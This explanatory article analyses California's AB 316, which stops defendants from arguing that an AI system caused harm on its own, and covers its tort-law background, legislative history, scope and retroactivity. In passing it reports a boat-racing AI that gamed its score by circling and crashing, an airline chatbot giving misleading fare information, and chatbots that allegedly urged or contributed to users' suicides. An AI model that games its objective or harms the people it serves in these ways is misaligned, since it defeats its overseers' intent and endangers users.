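# California's AB 316 and the defense that an AI system acted on its own

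## What the law says and the tort law behind it

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars defendants who developed, modified or used an artificial intelligence (AI) system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm on its own. Legislative analysts called this argument the "autonomy defense". The section creates no new right to sue and sets no penalty. An injured person still sues under older law, chiefly tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which a court can order compensation.

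The section comes from Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which Assemblymember Maggy Krell wrote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it became chapter 672 of that year's statutes, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. When it was signed, Krell called it "a simple but powerful guardrail", in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* is fewer than 130 words long.

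### The three subdivisions

Under subdivision (a), AI is a machine-based or otherwise engineered system, with any degree of autonomy, that can "infer" from its input what output to produce. The output must be able to affect physical or virtual surroundings. Legislators took this definition from a 2024 statute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill for committee members, illustrates the definition's breadth with examples ranging from search engines to the most advanced models.

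The prohibition in subdivision (b) applies when a plaintiff (the person who sues) alleges that AI caused harm and the defendant "developed, modified, or used" that AI. The argument that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" then does not count as a defense, even if the facts behind it are true, and the defendant "may not assert" it.

Under subdivision (c), a defendant may still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Each of these terms has a settled meaning in California tort law, and the reach of section 1714.46 depends on those meanings.

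### Negligence

The new rule, section 1714.46, comes shortly after section 1714, the state's general statute on carelessness. Section 1714 makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". Lawyers call this negligence and distinguish it from intentional torts such as battery.

Suppose that a grocery chain delivers orders by sidewalk robot. A robotics company built the robot and its navigation system, which makes that company the developer. The grocer put the robot to work in its own business and is therefore the deployer. One afternoon the robot meets a temporary barrier around some roadworks, turns off the sidewalk into a crosswalk against the signal, and knocks down a pedestrian who is reading her phone. She breaks a hip and sues. It later emerges that the robotics company, short of money, had skipped its planned tests on construction sites.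 (Legislative staff worked through a similar case in the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), with a self-driving car in place of the robot.)

To win in negligence the pedestrian must prove four things: duty, breach, causation and damage.

A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care toward the person who was hurt. Judges decide whether it exists. In California, they presume that it does and make an exception only where public policy clearly supports one. A company that sends heavy machines along public sidewalks would struggle to qualify for an exception.

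Breach is a failure to meet that duty. *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), a model instruction for civil juries published by the Judicial Council of California, sets the standard as what "a reasonably careful person" would have done in the same situation. The jury would therefore compare what the robotics company's people tested and left out with what a careful competitor would have done. It would not judge the robot's conduct by this standard, because only a person can be careless.

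Causation has two parts. The first, factual cause, requires the jury to find that the breach was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) explains as more than a remote or trivial factor. It need not be the only cause. In most cases, though, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. If the missing tests would never have revealed the problem with barriers, skipping them did not cause the broken hip, however careless the company was. The pedestrian must prove that the link is more likely than not, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

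The second part is legal cause, also known as proximate cause. Every event has an endless chain of factual causes, so courts cut the chain at some point for reasons of policy. They rely heavily on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have expected harm of this general kind. California courts do not require anyone to have predicted exactly how the harm came about. Nobody at the robotics company may have imagined that a barrier would send the robot into that crosswalk, but a collision with a pedestrian is one of the first accidents a careful engineer would consider.

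Foreseeability also comes up earlier in the case, when the court decides whether the defendant owed a duty. According to the notes for judges in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the court considers broadly whether this category of carelessness is likely enough to lead to this kind of injury. The jury then considers foreseeability twice on the particular facts, first in deciding whether the defendant was careless and again in deciding legal cause. A defendant who argues that an AI system's behavior was unforeseeable may therefore be disputing duty, carelessness or legal cause.

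Damage, the last element, is the loss itself. Here it would include the pedestrian's medical bills, lost wages and pain.

### Strict product liability

The pedestrian can also sue the robotics company under strict product liability, which does not depend on carelessness. Under this rule, those who make or sell a defective product are liable for the injuries it causes when people use it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2023) recognizes three types of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly fitted sensor. A design defect is present in every unit. A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings.

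*CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) gives one test for a design defect, which is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected. A jury could well conclude that people expect a delivery robot not to drive into them. The company might then be liable even if its testing had been excellent.

Even under strict liability, the pedestrian must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect was a substantial factor in her injury. She need not have bought the product, since California courts also protect bystanders. The defendant must have helped bring a product to market, and courts do not ordinarily apply the doctrine to services. The robotics company fits the rule easily because it sells a physical machine. The grocer probably does not, because it sells groceries and uses the robot to deliver them, so the pedestrian would need to show that the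 grocer was negligent.

### Denials and affirmative defenses

A defendant in a California civil case replies to the complaint in a document called an answer. Under *CA Civ Proc Code Section 431.30*, the defendant uses the answer to deny the plaintiff's allegations and to state "any new matter constituting a defense".

With a denial, the defendant disputes something the plaintiff has to prove. "Our tests were adequate" denies breach, and "The robot was nowhere near that street" denies causation. The defendant doesn't have to prove either statement and wins if the plaintiff fails to prove the opposite.

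New matter, which lawyers call an affirmative defense, is a reason for not paying some or all of the claim "even if everything the plaintiff says is true", as Public Counsel's guide for people without lawyers, *Responding to an Unverified Debt Collection Lawsuit* (2026), puts it. The defendant generally has to plead it at the start and prove it at trial.

Calling an argument an affirmative defense does not make it one if it only denies part of the plaintiff's case. In one employment dispute, a company listed "No Damages to Plaintiff" among 27 affirmative defenses. In the Santa Barbara County Superior Court's *Tentative Ruling*, the judge proposed to strike it because the plaintiff had already put damages in issue and the company was only denying them.

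Two affirmative defenses matter most for section 1714.46. One is superseding cause, a later, independent event so unexpected that the law treats it, rather than the defendant's conduct, as the cause of the harm. If a vandal had picked up the robot and thrown it off a bridge onto the pedestrian, the robotics company would have a fair claim to this defense. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) places the burden of proving it on the defendant.

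Comparative fault divides responsibility by percentage among everyone at fault, including the injured person. California's Supreme Court adopted it in 1975, in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.*, replacing a rule under which a careless plaintiff recovered nothing. According to the council's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), the defendant must prove that the plaintiff was negligent and that her negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. Her damages then fall by her percentage of the fault. A defendant could use this rule to argue that the pedestrian was partly at fault because of her phone.

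Subdivision (c) does not clearly separate denials from affirmative defenses. It lists "evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability" as a form of affirmative defense, although the plaintiff ordinarily has to prove causation. This is more likely loose wording than a change in who must prove causation. A literal reading might suggest that defendants now have to disprove it, but that is hard to reconcile with the bill's history. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis from before the Legislature added subdivision (c), states that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims and that defendants may rebut their evidence. The law firm Baker Botts takes the same view of the final text.

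### An AI system cannot be a defendant

The pedestrian can sue the robotics company or the grocer, but not the robot. In a passage reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, a California appeal court in 2010 restated the rule that a civil action can be brought only against a legal person, meaning a human being or an artificial person such as a corporation. A suit against anything else is void from the start.

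Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, surveyed the law as it then stood and found that it everywhere treats AI systems as objects rather than persons, so they can hold neither rights nor duties. They compare an AI system to a dog, whose owner the law holds responsible for compensation if it bites someone. They argue that some far more advanced systems might one day merit recognition as persons, but that today's chatbots do not. Utah passed a law in 2024 to rule out legal personhood for AI.

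An object owns nothing, so it could not pay a judgment either. If a court accepted that the robot alone was to blame, no one would be left to compensate the pedestrian for her hip injury. The Assembly's privacy committee asked the bill's opponents, "What recourse would injured plaintiffs have?"

### Where the autonomy defense would have entered

Suppose the robotics company's lawyers argue that no engineer wrote a rule sending the robot into the crosswalk. They say the navigation system learned to steer from data, encountered a new situation, and chose that route by itself. They conclude that the robot's choice, rather than the company, caused the accident.

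Before 2026, a company's lawyers could have used the defense that an AI system acted on its own in two ways. They could have denied legal cause, on the ground that nobody can foresee what such a system will do, or they could have pleaded the system's act as a superseding cause. Courts have described a superseding cause as the act "of a third person or other force", and a machine's decision might have counted as an "other force". The Assembly's analysts feared that a court might treat the AI's autonomy as an independent cause that breaks the chain of causation between the company's carelessness and the injury, though they acknowledged that no court had yet tested the argument.

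The defense that an AI system acted on its own would have faced trouble even without AB 316. Judges in negligence cases may instruct jurors, using the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), that a defendant does not avoid responsibility "just because some other person, condition, or event" also contributed. If a company skipped tests and its robot then took a wrong turn, that error looks much more like a result of the skipped tests than like an outside cause.

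Section 1714.46 bars the argument in both places, but the pedestrian must still prove her case. For negligence, she must show that the company should have run the construction-site tests and that the tests would probably have prevented the collision. If the company tested carefully, that claim fails and she must rely on product liability.

The company can also still present a good deal of evidence that resembles the forbidden argument. Its engineers could testify that no test known to the industry would have exposed the fault, which is relevant to breach and foreseeability, both protected by subdivision (c). They could not add that the company is blameless because the robot acted alone. The two statements may come close together in testimony, and the Legislature left it to judges to separate them.

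## How the bill came about and was amended

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

California's legislators found an example of a defendant blaming an AI system in a Canadian small-claims case against Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Air Canada charges less when a passenger travels because of a death in the immediate family. According to its chatbot, people who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the chatbot's reply linked to a page with a rule against such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions, applied well within the 90 days, and spent months emailing the airline without getting a refund. An airline representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading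 words".

The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. According to the decision by tribunal member Christopher Rivers, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian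 dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees.

California's Senate analysts quoted a BBC article that attributes the words "separate legal entity" to the airline, but the words are Rivers's paraphrase. The argument that the decision attributes to Air Canada was broader and cruder, since it would also have freed the airline from liability for its human staff, and the airline gave no reasons for it. Air Canada didn't argue that the chatbot had learned from data or that nobody could have foreseen its answer. It also didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so it is unclear from the decision whether the system would count as AI under section 1714.46. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a well-prepared autonomy defense would fare in a California court, and it was useful to the bill's supporters mainly because it was easy to understand.

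### What the author and sponsors feared

Krell, the bill's author, introduced AB 316 on 24 January 2025. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose or champion it. AB 316 had two: the Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego School of Law, and the Organization for Social Media Safety. The first version of the bill had only two subdivisions, the definition of AI and the prohibition, and applied to a defendant that "developed or used" AI.

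The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) lists 18 other AI bills from the same session. The Senate's judiciary committee noted SB 813, which took the opposite approach to liability. It would have created a presumption against liability for AI models that a designated private organization had certified.

In her statement to the committees, included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), Krell warned that harm from AI would worsen as companies competed more. She singled out AI on social media as a danger to young people. She argued that if companies knew in advance that they could not use the defense that an AI acted on its own, they would vet AI products more carefully, and there would always be a legal entity to hold to account. After the governor signed the bill, she said in a statement from her office that there had been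 multiple cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

The sponsors worried mostly about delay. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the Assembly that courts had needed 25 years to apply ordinary product liability law to Amazon's marketplace, and that after 20 years they were still working out how negligence and public nuisance law applied to social media companies. The median appeal alone takes about a year and a half in California. The Organization for Social Media Safety feared that "Big Social" would spend decades arguing in court that AI, rather than the company behind it, was to blame. Both groups wanted the Legislature to settle the question before the first such case.

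In its *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to Governor Newsom dated 10 September, the Children's Advocacy Institute argues that a successful autonomy defense would leave injured people without compensation and remove a developer's financial reason to be careful.

Much of the letter concerns other harms. It describes the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager, after which a coroner found that social media algorithms had shown her harmful material she had not requested. It also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone on Earth. These passages explain why the sponsors thought carelessness with AI was dangerous, but they do not show companies escaping liability by blaming AI. According to the letter, social media companies had been protected by Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from many claims over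 content that others post. AB 316 does not change Section 230.

Labor unions, a nurses' association and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent plaintiffs, also backed the bill. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a project of the campaign group California Common Cause, called it "a small step". The Initiative said in its letter, reprinted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that the bill would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove and that the Initiative would have preferred a full liability regime for AI.

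### Had anyone used the defense?

Legislative staff looked early on for cases in which a defendant had raised an autonomy defense. In its analysis of 25 March 2025, the Assembly Judiciary Committee said it knew of none in the United States and of only one attempt anywhere, *Moffatt*. The analysis is part of the bill file in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), a page from the nonprofit news organization's legislative tracker.

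The staff also looked for the defense in the most obvious case, a lawsuit by parents in Florida against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. The parents alleged that one of the chatbots had contributed to their child's suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing, among other things, that it provided a service rather than a product. It did not argue that the chatbot had acted alone. In other AI cases, according to the analysis, defendants had relied on free speech, Section 230, or gaps in the plaintiff's proof.

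The Senate's analysts wrote more cautiously that there were no examples of defendants using such defenses successfully, so some may have tried and failed. The Assembly's privacy committee made the strongest claim, calling the defense "theoretical" and unlikely to succeed.

The closest thing to a developer claiming that its AI acted on its own appears in the Children's Advocacy Institute's letter to Newsom. According to the letter, a researcher complained to Glimpse AI that its chatbot had urged a user to die by suicide. The company declined to act and described moderation of such speech as "censorship" of the AI's "language and thoughts". The institute took this as a sign of how technology companies would come to shift blame onto AI. It may be one, but Glimpse AI was responding to a complaint rather than a lawsuit, and it was arguing about free speech rather than causation.

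The committee staff's search could have missed an autonomy defense raised in a trial court, because defendants often plead long lists of affirmative defenses and most of those pleadings never lead to a published decision. Still, a claim that AI developers had already tried the defense would need a named case to support it. The only litigant named in the legislative record is Air Canada, and *Moffatt* does not identify who built the airline's chatbot.

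Almost nobody had used the defense, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee called the bill "largely preemptive". The privacy committee's staff expected the issue to grow as AI systems became less predictable. They cited an experiment by Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, in which an AI system learned to play a boat-racing game. The system scored more points by circling in a harbor, hitting other boats and catching fire, than it could by winning the race. The staff expected that some harmful actions by future systems would not trace back to any human design choice, and they thought the bill could matter most in those cases.

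### The opponents' case

TechNet, a network of technology executives, was the only registered opponent when the Assembly Judiciary Committee heard the bill in March. By the privacy committee's hearing on 6 May, the California Chamber of Commerce (the state's main business lobby) and Chamber of Progress (a technology trade group) also opposed the bill.

Krell had already amended the bill on 28 April, adding the word "modified" to the prohibition. The change was probably meant to cover a company that alters someone else's model and then argues that it neither built the system nor used it. The amendment broadened the bill and did not address TechNet's objections.

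TechNet argued that the bill would keep courts from considering "foreseeability, design diligence, and user error." It said a company could then face something close to strict liability for any harm that a plaintiff linked to AI, and that frivolous suits would follow. TechNet also objected that the bill treated developers and users alike without telling courts how to determine causation or fault when several parties contributed to a system. It warned that unpredictable liability might lead companies to stop investing in AI or adding it to their products.

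Chamber of Progress objected that the bill restricted what defendants could argue without first addressing when plaintiffs could sue. It said liability for AI required a careful balance among those who build the underlying models, those who build applications on them, and those who use the applications. California was still discussing that balance. The group predicted a flood of lawsuits at every level of the software industry and warned that they would endanger the more than $20 billion a year that the industry pays toward the state's social programs.

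The privacy committee's staff dismissed both groups' objections, writing that the bill did not alter the basis for liability and that neither group had explained why a defendant should be able to escape it by blaming its tool. This was a fair answer to the warnings about innovation, for which the opponents had given little argument. TechNet's point about evidence deserved more attention, because the text at that stage prohibited one argument without stating what a defendant could still argue. A cautious judge might have read the prohibition broadly.

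Josh Lowenthal and Tina McKinnor voted against the bill in the privacy committee. It passed the full Assembly on 19 May by 70 votes to 1, with McKinnor opposed.

The opposition shrank and its argument narrowed in the Senate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its hearing on 24 June no longer lists Chamber of Progress among the opponents. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote jointly that they understood the aim of stopping defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, but they now feared that courts would read the bill to exclude "any evidence related to an AI or automated system". They pointed out that such evidence could bear on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other parties. The committee replied that the bill did not change the ordinary burden of proof or the right of rebuttal, and it passed the bill unanimously without amending it.

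### The cost estimate

The original bill's digest marked it as not needing review by a fiscal committee, but the Senate still sent it to its Appropriations Committee.

That committee's analysis, for a hearing on 7 July, describes the likely costs as "unknown, potentially significant". The committee reasoned that removing a defense could help plaintiffs win and so encourage people to file more suits. Each eight-hour court day costs about $10,500 in staff time, so ten extra days would cost about $105,000, and the committee thought the total could reach hundreds of thousands. The state does not fund its courts according to workload, so extra cases might also slow service for everyone else.

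State and local agencies would lose the autonomy defense along with private companies. These agencies use AI for tasks such as writing police reports and assessing risk in criminal justice, and the committee also expected that they might face more liability and higher insurance premiums.

The committee did not estimate how many suits to expect, and probably could not have. Its forecast of more suits is also hard to reconcile with the Assembly privacy committee's view that the defense would probably have failed anyway, since banning it would then change the outcome of few cases. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the bill would reduce litigation, because lawyers could no longer file motions and appeals over an unsettled question. Both predictions could be right if more suits were filed but each took less time.

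On 7 July the committee placed AB 316 on its suspense file, where it holds bills with notable costs to consider together later. On 17 July the Children's Advocacy Institute sent a further letter of support, *Support and Co-Sponsorship of AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The committee voted 7 to 0 to release the bill on 29 August.

### The September amendment

Until 2 September the bill contained only a definition and a prohibition. The assurance that defendants could still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault, appeared only in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. Courts may consult such analyses to interpret an unclear statute, but they are not law.

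On 2 September the Senate amended the bill on the floor to add subdivision (c). Its wording closely follows the opponents' joint letter and protects evidence on the three subjects they had named: causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for senators about to vote on the amended bill, describes the change as a clarification, which is consistent with what the judiciary committee had said in June. Defendants still benefited, because their lawyers could now cite the statute itself. The amendment did not address Chamber of Progress's broader complaint that the Legislature should first decide when plaintiffs can sue.

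The Senate passed the amended bill on 8 September with no votes against it. Because the Senate had changed the text, the Assembly had to approve it again, and did so the next day. The votes below are from LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), a legislative tracking page.

| Date in 2025 | Body | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12 | 0 |
| 6 May | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 11 | 2 |
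| 19 May | Full Assembly | 70 | 1 |
| 24 June | Senate Judiciary Committee | 12 | 0 |
| 29 August | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7 | 0 |
| 8 September | Full Senate, with subdivision (c) | 38 | 0 |
| 9 September | Full Assembly, with subdivision (c) | 78 | 0 |

The Children's Advocacy Institute told Newsom that the Senate amendments had "removed opposition to the bill". The official record appears to contradict this. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis, finished on the evening of 3 September, still lists the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opponents and reprints their joint letter.

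The dates weaken that contradiction. Staff verified the list on 2 September, the day of the amendment, when the two groups may not yet have had time to respond. The names and the letter also match those in the previous edition, the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) of 30 August, and the amendment was meant to address the letter's complaint. The California Assembly's analysis for its final vote is no better evidence of continuing opposition, because it reprints TechNet's objection from March, including a typing error. CalMatters lists all three groups as opposed but gives no dates.

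The institute's claim is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. It was writing eight days after the amendment to the governor, whose staff could easily have checked with the opponents. But neither September analysis records a withdrawal, and a group can stop objecting without becoming neutral. The unanimous floor votes do not confirm the claim either, because both Senate committees had passed the bill without a vote against it while the two groups openly opposed it.

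Newsom received the bill on 16 September and signed it on 13 October. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that would have required developers of powerful AI models to adopt safeguards against critical harms and would have created a state body to oversee them.

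## Which systems, defendants and lawsuits are covered

The scope of Section 1714.46 depends on the phrases "artificial intelligence", "developed, modified, or used" and "an action". The Legislature did not limit any of them by size, industry or degree of risk, unlike SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which targeted powerful AI models.

### What counts as artificial intelligence

The definition comes from AB 2885, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *California Seeks to Have Consistent Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Several California statutes already used the term "artificial intelligence" without defining it, and legislators were proposing many competing definitions. In its analysis of the bill, *AB 2885* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted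 63 bills and resolutions mentioning AI in the 2023–24 session, up from 13 in the session before. The committee wanted a single broad definition that later bills could adopt and narrow for their own purposes. AB 316 adopted the definition without narrowing it.

Bauer-Kahan adapted the wording from a 2023 definition by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The words "engineered or" apparently come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The committee thought they might help the definition cover future systems that run on living tissue instead of silicon.

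To qualify, a system must have an objective, take in input and produce output that can affect its surroundings, all of which ordinary software does. The system must also "infer" how to turn the input into the output, and it is mainly this requirement that separates AI from other programs. The committee explained it in terms of machine learning, in which a program derives a model from data during training and then uses that model to turn each new input into an output.

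The phrase "varies in its level of autonomy" excludes very little. The Assembly's privacy committee meant it to cover systems at every level of autonomy, although read literally it might require a single system's autonomy to change. Search engines, the algorithms that rank social media feeds, and frontier models (the most capable AI models of their day) therefore count, and the committee named all three in its analysis of AB 316. The law firm O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) describes the law too narrowly, as applying to "generative AI", meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. A fraud detector or a self-driving car also meets the definition.

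A simple thermostat that turns on the heating whenever the room drops below 19 degrees falls outside AB 316's definition of AI. It has an objective, an input and an output, but it infers nothing because a person wrote the rule. A spreadsheet formula that adds up a column is excluded for the same reason. A thermostat that learns a household's habits and works out its own schedule does infer.

Systems between these extremes are harder to classify. The nearest official guidance is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which covers the EU AI Act's definition of AI, worded almost the same as AB 316's. The guidelines are not binding even in Europe, but a California judge without local precedent might consult them. The Commission excludes standard spreadsheets, database searches and forecasts that only repeat a historical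 average. It includes expert systems, such as early programs for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions from knowledge that human specialists have encoded. The California committee linked inference to training on data, so a court that followed its account might exclude expert systems.

The Commission also excludes some systems built on established statistical methods such as logistic regression, which estimates a probability from past data. One reason is that people have used such systems for many years. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects that a system's age should be irrelevant. The objection is especially strong in California, whose statute has no exception for old or simple methods.

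| System | How it produces its output | AI under section 1714.46? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a fixed setting | A rule that a person wrote | No |
| Spreadsheet formula | A calculation that a person specified | No |
| Expert system for diagnosis | Deduction from specialists' encoded knowledge | Unclear |
| Credit score from a regression model | Weights fitted to data on past borrowers | Probably |
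| Thermostat that learns a household's habits | A model derived from data | Yes |
| Search engine, social media feed or chatbot | Models trained on data | Yes |

Other California rules depend more on what a tool does than on how it works. State employment regulations exempt spreadsheets and calculators unless they make decisions about employment benefits, according to CalChamber's *California Modifies Employment Discrimination Regulations to Include Automated-Decision Systems*. The National Law Review explains that the state's privacy rules can also apply to a spreadsheet that replaces human decision-making. In a draft of those rules, the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, gave the example of a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to dismiss. Those formulas would probably not count as AI under section 1714.46.

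Misclassifying a borderline system would rarely change the result of a lawsuit. A defendant who claimed that its system fell outside section 1714.46's definition would have to argue that the system was too simple to infer anything yet independent enough to cause the harm by itself, and few juries would believe both.

### Who "developed, modified, or used" the AI

Suppose an AI company trains a general language model. A second company fine-tunes it, or trains it further on narrower data, in this case old job applications. A software firm, the integrator, builds the fine-tuned model into a recruitment program. A county government, the deployer, buys the program to fill vacancies at its hospitals. One of its personnel officers, the end user, asks the program to rank the applicants for a nursing job. The program puts nearly everyone over 50 at the bottom, and one of those applicants sues.

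Baker Botts reads the phrase as covering the whole supply chain: the original model's developer, the fine-tuner, the integrator and the organization that deploys the product. The ordinary meaning of the words supports this, because the AI company developed the model, the fine-tuner modified it, the integrator developed the finished program and the county used it. The county cannot raise the autonomy defense even if it had little idea how the model worked.

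The personnel officer also used the AI, and Section 1714.46 has no exception for individuals. But the section limits what a defendant can argue, and older law still determines who can be a defendant. In *Reno v. Baird* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under the state's employment discrimination statute, so the applicant may not be able to sue the officer under it.

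An AI company whose model another business fine-tuned for a recruitment program might argue that AB 316 does not cover it, because the fine-tuned model is a different AI that it did not develop. The statute does not specify how much of a system a defendant must have built. A court would probably reject the argument, because the original model is still part of the program and the Legislature added "modified" to cover more companies, not to release the original developer. The AI company could still present evidence that the fine-tuner was at fault.

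A shop that sells a boxed AI toy more clearly falls outside section 1714.46, because it has not developed or modified the toy, and selling a product is not normally a way of using it. The shop could still be sued, since California's strict product liability extends to retailers. The autonomy defense would help it little, because strict liability does not depend on carelessness. A company that only rents computing power to an AI developer may also fall outside the section.

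AB 316 covers employers that use AI to hire, assess or dismiss people. Employers were already liable for discrimination when they used these tools, and AB 316 removes one possible defense. State regulations that took effect three months before AB 316 confirm that an employer's use of an automated decision system can violate discrimination law, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore overstated the bill's effect in a November 2025 note to public agencies, which concluded from AB 316 that employers "may therefore be liable for discrimination" arising from an AI tool.

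AB 316 does not exempt public agencies either, so they cannot use the autonomy defense, but they keep protections that private companies lack. Under California's Government Claims Act, a public body is liable for a tort only if a statute makes it liable. Before suing, an injured person must usually present a claim to the agency within six months. The act also gives officials immunity for many policy decisions.

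### Civil lawsuits of every kind

AB 316 applies only to civil suits, although it uses the word "action", which in California's Code of Civil Procedure also covers criminal prosecutions. The bill's title describes it as "relating to civil actions", and its prohibition concerns harm "to the plaintiff". In a criminal case, the state brings the charge, and the injured person is usually a witness rather than a party. Someone charged with a crime can therefore still argue that an AI system acted alone, and prosecutors must still prove whatever intent or criminal negligence the offense requires.

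The rule extends beyond negligence to other civil claims. The Assembly's privacy committee wrote that it applies to "any civil action" and a "broad range of wrongdoing", and discussed defamation, fraud, discrimination and price-fixing. A single suit can combine several legal theories. Mealey's reports in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) that a father's suit over his son's suicide includes product liability claims and claims under California's unfair competition law, and that Google asked a court in San Jose in May 2026 to dismiss it.

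The words "to the plaintiff" may leave a gap in public enforcement. When California's attorney general sues a company for civil penalties, the plaintiff is the People of the State of California, but the harm is to individual consumers. A company could therefore argue that section 1714.46 does not apply to such a suit. The state might answer that harm to the public is harm to the People. The committee analyses do not discuss the problem.

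It is also unclear whether the rule applies in arbitration, a private procedure that many companies require in their terms of service, because "action" ordinarily means a court proceeding. An arbitrator applying California law would probably follow the rule. But if the arbitrator ignored it, the injured person would have little recourse, since California courts do not usually overturn an arbitrator's decision for a legal mistake.

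### Harm done before 2026

Suppose a man died in June 2025 after months of conversations with a chatbot, and his family's lawsuit comes to trial in 2027. The company may argue that the chatbot acted on its own only if section 1714.46 does not apply to events before 1 January 2026.

California law presumes that a new statute does not apply retroactively. Section 3 of the Civil Code provides that no part of the code is retroactive "unless expressly so declared", and section 1714.46 contains no such declaration. In *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a statute without one applies retroactively only if other sources provide very clear evidence that this was intended. The plaintiff was injured in 1980. In 1986 voters passed Proposition 51, which reduced what a partly responsible defendant may have to pay, and the court refused to apply it to his claim.

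The closest comparison is the neighboring section of the code, 1714.45, which gave tobacco companies immunity from certain product liability suits from 1988 until the Legislature repealed that immunity, effective 1 January 1998. In *Myers v. Philip Morris Companies, Inc* (2002), the plaintiff's claim arose after the repeal but concerned earlier conduct. The California Supreme Court held that the repeal was not retroactive. It explained in a companion case that the companies kept their immunity for what they had done during those ten years. The California Court of Appeal then had the Supreme Court's answer when it faced the same question in *Souders v. Philip Morris*, which included a wrongful death claim that arose in 1999.

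If courts treat section 1714.46 in the same way, the date of the company's conduct will matter more than the date of the death. A developer might point to a 2025 release date even when someone died in 2026, but a company that kept its chatbot running into 2026 was still acting after the law changed. The comparison is imperfect because tobacco companies could rely on a statutory immunity, whereas no court had ever accepted the autonomy defense.

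The family could respond that section 1714.46 regulates trials and that their trial has not yet happened. This argument relies on the California Supreme Court's *Tapia v. Superior Court* (1991). Robert Alan Tapia faced a death-penalty trial for a killing in February 1989. Voters later changed several rules of criminal procedure, and the trial judge proposed to question prospective jurors himself under the new rules, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. The Supreme Court held that rules for conducting trials apply to every trial held after they take effect, even if the crime came first. A 2000 decision, quoted in Alexi's *What is the effect of a retroactive statute on the conduct of trials?*, used the same reasoning outside criminal law.

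Applying section 1714.46 to past acts seems retroactive, even though the words "may not assert" resemble a rule for trials. The section also provides that AI autonomy "shall not be a defense", and in *Tapia* the court gave a law that "eliminates a defense to a criminal charge" as an example of one that would be retroactive if applied to past acts. The same reasoning applies to a civil defense. In *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004), the court looked at a law's practical effect instead of its label. The new rule in that case let plaintiffs use workplace safety regulations to prove negligence, and the court refused to apply it to an earlier construction accident. Removing an argument that could defeat a claim seems at least as substantial a change.

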